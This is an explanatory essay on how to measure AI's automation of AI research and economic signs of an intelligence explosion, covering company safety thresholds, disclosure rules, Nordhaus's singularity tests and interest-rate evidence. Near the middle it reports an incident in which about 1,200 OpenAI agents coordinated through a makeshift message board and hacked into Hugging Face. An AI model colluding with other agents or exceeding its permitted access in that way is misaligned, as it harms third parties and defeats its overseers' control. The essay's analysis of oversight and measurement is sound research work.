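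These measures are least sensitive when automation is nearly complete. By Amdahl's law, raising AI's share of the work from 95% to 99% could make research up to five times faster, but measurement error could easily hide a change of four percentage points. Chan and colleagues give the example of a single remaining human task, such as setting the direction of research, whose automation could speed up progress dramatically but barely change the figures.

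### Which readings would separate the rival expectations

In January 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government and universities. The participants often misunderstood one another because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed, and the report describes four of these ideas.

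| Expectation | Does progress keep speeding up? | Does research still need people? |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Yes | Hardly at all in the end |
| Fizzle | No, because each gain in AI yields too little further gain | Less and less |
| Amdahl's law | No, because the tasks AI can't do hold up the rest | Yes, for those tasks |
| Expanding pie | Possibly | Yes, because new kinds of work keep appearing |

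In principle, the pace of progress and the work left for people would distinguish these four. But they look much the same in the early years, because in all of them AI does a growing share of the work and research goes somewhat faster.

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away what it doesn't expect. When AI struggles with a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a bottleneck, while people who expect fast progress see a short-lived problem with the tools. When AI takes over more research tasks, the first group can reply that those tasks were the easiest to describe and check.

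They still think indicators are worth collecting, and they list 14. They mark three as especially valuable and easy to collect now: the length of tasks AI can do, the pace of progress in AI research, and the impressions of AI researchers. Impressions are the weakest of the three, given how badly the programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed.

The list of tasks that researchers do is the best indicator of an expanding pie, in which people keep finding new work that AI can't take over. If this happens, people will probably remain necessary for some time. Toner and colleagues include this indicator but seem to underrate it, since they don't mark it as especially valuable.

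They also arrange research skills as a ladder, from engineering up through running experiments and having ideas to setting strategy. When they wrote, they knew of no tests for the top two rungs, and they warn that much of the evidence about those rungs may arrive only shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest timing how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs. In an early result from near the top of the ladder, models designed tests for METR, but none were useful to its staff.

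### Evidence named in advance

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a LessWrong post from the same month, goes further. It lists observations that would make a takeoff driven by software alone more likely, and grades many of them. Most concern either the return to research, which has to be above 1 for such a takeoff, or whether experiments need so much compute that they hold research back.

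| Observation | Strength |
|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after chip supplies come close to their limits | Strong |
| A good trial, or a study that separates labour from compute, finds compounding gains | Strong |
| Groups with little compute, such as universities, keep making large contributions | Strong |
| Ideas from small experiments carry over to large models | Strong |
| Companies with less compute keep up through talent | Medium |
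| AI coders make programmers much more productive | Weak |
| Mathematical or conceptual work proves especially useful for AI | Weak |

By this grading, the productivity figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are weak evidence, because the writer thinks AI's research taste will probably limit progress more than its coding once AI does all the work. The first observation can't be made yet because companies are still adding chips quickly, but it would deserve a much larger likelihood ratio than any sign so far. If it were five to ten times as likely before a takeoff as otherwise, seeing it would raise a 10% probability of a takeoff to between 36% and 53%.

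The writer expects "reasonably decisive evidence by 2030". A commenter objects that a takeoff may depend on some mental ability that AI can scale up and people can't, in which case measuring human research is of little use. The commenter adds that even if early AI researchers don't set off an explosion, a later and more capable generation still could. The writer replies that AI labour may at first resemble a large human workforce, so today's returns are still informative. That seems right for the start of a takeoff. But the commenter's second point means that seeing no sign of a takeoff by 2030 would be much weaker evidence about 2050 than about the following few years.

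### The companies' own thresholds

The leading companies' safety frameworks call for stronger precautions when a model passes certain thresholds, and Chan and colleagues compare the thresholds for self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model as useful as giving each of its researchers "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below that level in September, although it says it has built an automated research intern. The two statements are compatible, but they depend on OpenAI's own judgement of where the line falls between an intern and a mid-career engineer.

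Anthropic's threshold is easier to quantify. An earlier version referred to fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version in force since July, which has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. The company wrote in its November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The wording isn't quite an admission, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to mention anything that might later matter to investors.

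Cotra, who had no part in METR's study of Anthropic, thinks the company has already met the policy's threshold of a doubled pace. METR estimated the speed-up at about twofold, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to establish that the pace has doubled. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, so Cotra's reading is reasonable.

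The choice of starting point can change such estimates greatly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports two calculations that Anthropic made with its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress sped up 1.86-fold if the faster trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends heavily on a single jump over two months.

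A test of pace alone would also give false alarms. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which people developed. Anthropic's second condition is meant to exclude such cases, but applying it requires separating AI's contribution from that of new methods and extra chips.

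Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to convert staff productivity gains into overall research progress. Staff put their own speed-up at about fourfold, and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the second estimate. Its guess is that progress would double if AI made people's work about five times faster, and it puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at about eight. If the fivefold guess is right, a true fourfold gain would already have been close to the threshold in the spring. The staff's estimate may well have been too high, but a safety rule that depends on whether the required gain is 5-fold or 40-fold needs better evidence than a survey.

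### The warning of September 2026

In September more than 20 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

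They consider an intelligence explosion possible but uncertain, and think productivity gains from AI are still too small to start one. A tentative extrapolation suggests that AI could do research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They argue that governments must prepare beforehand, because progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

A calculation in their supplement suggests how short the warning could be. It assumes that AI does all the research, nothing else holds progress back, and software efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months. With the average of published estimates for three areas of AI, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. The pace takes over nine months to double, then less than eight more to reach ten times its starting level. A government that received figures once a year would get at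 most one report during the second period.

The estimates behind this are shaky. In two of the three areas, the plausible range for the return to research includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The calculation also sets λ, the exponent for research labour, at 1.40, although duplicated effort should keep it at 1 or below. If λ is 1 and the return to research stays the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17, a small difference for anyone planning a response. Both periods begin at full automation, so the earlier years of partial automation would give extra warning to anyone with access to good measurements.

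Chan, Winter and colleagues ask governments to do three things:

- See what is happening, by considering standard reports to governments and auditors on how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how companies divide spending among people, experiments and AI labour.
- Gain ways to steer it, such as safety conditions for further development, tools to verify international agreements, and options to pause particular research workloads in data centres.
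- Prepare for the consequences, with emergency plans and stronger safeguards against the abuse of power.

They also suggest placing outside inspectors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants, and reporting incidents that involve internal AI systems. In one such incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on security tests, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face.

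The paper summarizes the case for concern well but relies largely on evidence that was already public. Anyone who has already taken that evidence into account has little reason to raise their estimate because famous researchers find it worrying. Agreement among senior people at rival companies is more useful as a sign that requests for data might succeed.

### What companies publish and what the law requires

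AI test results are public, and METR and Epoch AI use them to track trends. But Anthropic acknowledges that these tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside AI companies.

In September, Anthropic voluntarily published some of that evidence in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a first snapshot of how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If AI did that 26% instantly but gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators lasting access to its systems.

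OpenAI published the trend in its models' pretraining loss in November, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it in particular skills. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that Pachocki wants companies to set limits based partly on loss, and to cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees advantages and drawbacks in this. One difficulty is that loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could speed up that stage a great deal without any change in its loss curve.

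Companies keep many of the most useful figures private, including detailed research budgets, records of how staff spend their time, and AI's part in decisions about major training runs. Anthropic said it redacted evidence from the study by METR (2026) to avoid helping other AI developers. This problem will persist because a number that shows exactly how AI speeds up research is also valuable to a competitor. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend confidential reports to governments, perhaps with the figures combined into industry-wide totals.

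No law yet requires a standard set of these measures. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but not to report how much research the models do. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, though Toner and colleagues point out that it may not cover models that a company uses only internally, outside the EU. Chan, Winter and colleagues reviewed the current reporting rules, including New York's, and concluded that they either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what companies must report.

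Toner and colleagues also see risks in strict requirements. AI companies already share a good deal with government agencies informally, and might share less if lawyers had to approve every disclosure. A fixed list of measures could go out of date. They suggest softer methods where possible, along with legal protection for employees who report dangerous developments that break no law.

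## Economic tests for an approaching singularity

Governments publish statistics on output, wages and investment every few months, and a large enough change in AI would eventually affect them, even if AI companies kept their research figures private. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out what signs to look for. He asked whether progress in computing and AI would cross a boundary after which economic growth keeps speeding up, and concluded that no such singularity was near.

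### How machines could make growth accelerate

Cheap computing doesn't by itself make an economy grow fast, because people also need goods such as food, and most production also needs labour, energy and materials. In Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends on how easily businesses can replace workers with "information capital", such as computers and software, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1.25, a 1% fall in the price of capital relative to labour leads businesses to use 1.25% more capital per worker, so capital's share of their spending rises. If it is 0.8, they use only 0.8% more, and capital's share falls.

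With an elasticity below 1, computers eventually stop mattering much to growth, however fast they improve, because labour takes nearly all the spending and the supply of labour grows slowly. With an elasticity above 1, growth accelerates. If α is capital's share of income, then

growth of output = α × (improvement in capital + growth in its quantity) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Suppose the workforce is constant, capital gets 10% better each year and its quantity grows by 5%. Output grows 6% a year if α is 40%, and 12% if α is 80%. Faster growth also leaves more money to invest, so the quantity of capital grows faster too.

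Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant workforce, capital that improves 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages were rising 200% a year by year 80, because workers kept a tiny share of an enormous output.

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the rate of innovation in this simulation never changes. Nothing in it corresponds to AI that designs better AI, so an economic singularity could happen without an intelligence explosion. In the late stages the growth *rate* rises exponentially, as in Ord's A log A example, so output doesn't become infinite on any date.

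### Nordhaus's six tests

A January 2017 draft of the paper applies six tests to American data that run to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and the data can't show which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
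| Capital's share of income rises | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Up, mostly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Official statistics miss a surge in productivity | Some gains were missing, but no broad surge | Negative |

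For the two positive tests, Nordhaus estimated how long each trend would take to reach a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth reaches that level when capital's share of income passes 80%. At its recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital.

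Nordhaus calls this kind of projection "clearly a primitive exercise", and the dates are the weakest part of the paper. Extending a straight line through past data assumes that past trends will continue, which is the point in dispute. The elasticity could also change. Estimates made before 2015 describe machines that could do only part of what workers do, whereas Korinek models AGI as machines that add to the workforce. In that model, output grows faster because people can build more of every input. In a similar example from Nordhaus, cutting an aeroplane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite.

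The tests are better for checking whether an economic singularity had begun by 2015, and Nordhaus was surely right on that question. They are less suited to tracking change over time, which is how he hoped they would be used.

### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched such a scoreboard in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* explains that the tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It drops the elasticity of substitution because timely estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also leaves out productivity gains that official statistics miss because there is no regular data on them, but the lab plans to add them.

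The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way before a takeoff, which makes it hard to use as a warning. The ratio could rise at first, since some kinds of capital might multiply before automation raised output much. Later, each machine would produce more and more, and the ratio would fall.

Adding new measures brings the total to 12. The table gives the results from the update of 1 July 2026.

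| Evidence of takeoff | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in output per hour, in total factor productivity and in energy use; capital's share of electronics spending down the whole supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |

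Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. The supply-chain measures trace a dollar spent on a product back through every supplier to calculate how much goes to owners of capital rather than workers. A capital share of 100% would mean machines could make more machines without human labour.

To rate an indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997. They then simulate many ways the series could have continued if it had stayed near its 2010 level, with the usual fluctuations, and compare the latest one-year average with these simulations. They count an average at or above the 80th percentile as mild evidence of takeoff, at or above the 95th as strong evidence, and at or below the 20th as evidence against it.

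In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong. By July, it had moved the real interest rate from neutral to mild, leaving six neutral, four mild and two strong. It saw no decisive evidence of takeoff in either month.

The count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If nothing had changed since 2010, about a fifth of the indicators, or two or three of the 12, would reach the mild level by chance. The two strong indicators have also been rising since long before modern AI. The simulations hold each trend flat after 2010, so a series that keeps climbing at its old pace can reach the strong level. The lab chose this design because it treats a persistent trend as evidence, but a trend that started decades before ChatGPT would probably have continued with or without a takeoff. Four of the other ten indicators were at the mild level in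 July, and chance alone would produce about two.

The neutral readings are more informative. Capital's share of electronics spending is flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign yet that machines are building other machines with less human work.

Productivity is more disputed. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, estimated that American productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade. He thinks businesses are entering a "harvest phase", in which earlier investment in AI starts to pay off. But his lab's tracker still shows no break from recent levels in output per hour. Even if he is right, productivity growth of 2.7% would be far too slow to count as a singularity.

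The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks jobs, using payroll records from 25,000 firms. Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that since ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment has grown in both groups, by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. The decline among young workers would be some evidence that machines can substitute for labour if AI were causing it, but the cause is unclear. A Danish study found the same age pattern but no connection with whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI, and another study attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work.

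### Data centres and GDP

AI companies add to output by building data centres, whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive. The effect on GDP is smaller than the spending, because GDP excludes imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that pays for imported chips, GDP rises by only $30 million. Growth from construction is poor evidence of a takeoff, because companies would spend just as much on data centres even if AI later disappointed them.

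The spending does show that the companies expect their profits to grow. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are about twice as high. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. But they could be wrong, and some of the profits they hope for would come from taking one another's customers, which wouldn't make the economy grow.

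### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors act on what they expect, so long-term interest rates could change years before output does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect explosive growth will save less. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in twenty years has little reason to go without things now, and might prefer to borrow. If many people save less or borrow more, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

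In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between different times. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Chow and colleagues also tested the link using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters that cover 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates. But expected growth was far below 30% in every country, so applying the result to a takeoff means extrapolating well beyond the data.

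Chow and colleagues first posted the argument online in early 2023, when real interest rates over 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Low rates are weaker evidence against a takeoff than this suggests, because rates respond much less to a possible takeoff than to a certain one. A safe bond pays the same amount whatever happens, and that payment is worth most to people in futures where they haven't become rich, so those futures largely determine the bond's price. Suppose consumption per person grows 1% a year for twenty years, and then either continues at that rate or grows 30% a year for the next ten. With the same values of ρ and σ, the thirty-year real rate depends on how likely investors think the faster growth is.

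| Probability of explosive growth | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

Ordinary interest rates would show that investors are far from certain of explosive growth. But if investors gave it a 10% chance, rates would differ by only 0.3 percentage points, which other influences could easily hide. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe one debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about how AI affects interest rates and another about tariffs and other fiscal policy.

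In Stanford's July reading, the ten-year real rate was elevated but not clearly outside its historical range. This is at most weak evidence of a takeoff by 2036, and a ten-year rate can't show what investors expect for the 2040s.

Economists also disagree about whether good news for AI should raise interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier.

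In the simplest model, this would mean each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or made an extreme outcome less likely. Investors would be reacting strangely to faster AI progress in either case. Thirty such reductions in expected growth would add up to about 1.5 percentage points, a large part of normal growth. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI might move wealth towards people who own shares, leaving the buyers of safe bonds worried about their own incomes. It might also enrich households that save a lot, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

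In one theoretical model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Chow and colleagues list exceptions to their own rule. Greater uncertainty about the future makes people save more, and new products can keep extra money valuable even to the rich. For example, someone who expects to be able to buy thirty more years of healthy life in 2045 has a strong reason to save.

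The type of release also seems to matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields move in one direction after releases of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in the opposite direction after releases of closed models, whose parameters companies keep private. These effects could partly cancel out, so the overall level of rates might barely move even if investors took AI very seriously.

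Investors may also be wrong. They are no better placed than AI researchers to judge a technology that nobody has built, and a trader who bet correctly on human extinction could not collect the winnings. Until economists agree on whether an approaching takeoff should raise or lower interest rates, the level of rates should not change anyone's estimate of a takeoff by much.

### Takeoff measured in doublings of output

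Some researchers define takeoff by economic growth. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If no four-year doubling precedes the one-year doubling, the takeoff is fast.

World output grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, output doubles in four years. That takes growth of 19% a year, almost exactly Nordhaus's threshold for an economic singularity. Chow and colleagues set the threshold at 30%, which doubles output in about two years and eight months.

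Even a curve that reaches infinity can count as slow. Suppose output is 1/(T − t), where t is time in years and T is the date when output would become infinite. Output doubles over the four years from T − 8 to T − 4, and the first one-year doubling runs from T − 2 to T − 1. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling starts, so governments would have some time to notice it.

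Christiano expects a slow takeoff, because weaker AI systems should already be transforming the economy before the most powerful ones arrive. Economic statistics could give warning of a slow takeoff as he defines it, since they would show several years of unprecedented growth before the fastest changes came. They might show nothing unusual in a fast takeoff until it was nearly over.

### Whether the warning would come in time

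In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that researchers overrate world output as a measure and that AI could take over before economic growth accelerates. An AI company could use its best models only for its own research. If software alone drove the takeoff, the company would need few new factories, and its models could improve enormously before it sold anything they made.

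The size of the AI industry adds to the problem. An industry that makes up 0.5% of the economy and doubles in a year adds only half a percentage point to growth, about as much as an ordinary good year might. Averaging causes further delay. If annual growth jumped from 2% to 6% and stayed there, the one-year average that Stanford uses would reach only 4% after six months. In the calculation by Chan, Winter and colleagues, AI progress becomes ten times faster about 17 months after AI takes over all the research. Economists might spend most of that period debating whether one year of high growth was due to chance.

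The reply is that a real transformation must eventually appear in the economy. The Stanford researchers chose direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators" for this reason. If AI made progress many times faster in every field, yet output, energy use and incomes stayed on their old trends for decades, it would be hard to say what had been transformed. AI companies also can't inflate national productivity figures the way they can inflate a benchmark score by training a model to do well on it.

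Both sides seem right, because they are talking about different periods. Economic data are good evidence about whether a transformation has already happened, but weak evidence about the next few years. The neutral growth figures count heavily against the claim that one has already happened. Suppose there is an 85% chance of seeing no clear break in growth if a takeoff is less than five years away, and a 95% chance if it isn't. The lack of a break then lowers a 10% probability of a near takeoff to about 9%. It should have almost no effect on an estimate for 2050, since nobody would expect explosive growth to show up 24 years early.

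Nordhaus warns that faster productivity growth can have other causes, so a few years of 4% growth would be ambiguous evidence of a takeoff. Growth of 10% a year in an already rich country would be much harder to explain without AI, especially if it continued while employment fell and capital's share of electronics spending rose towards 100%.
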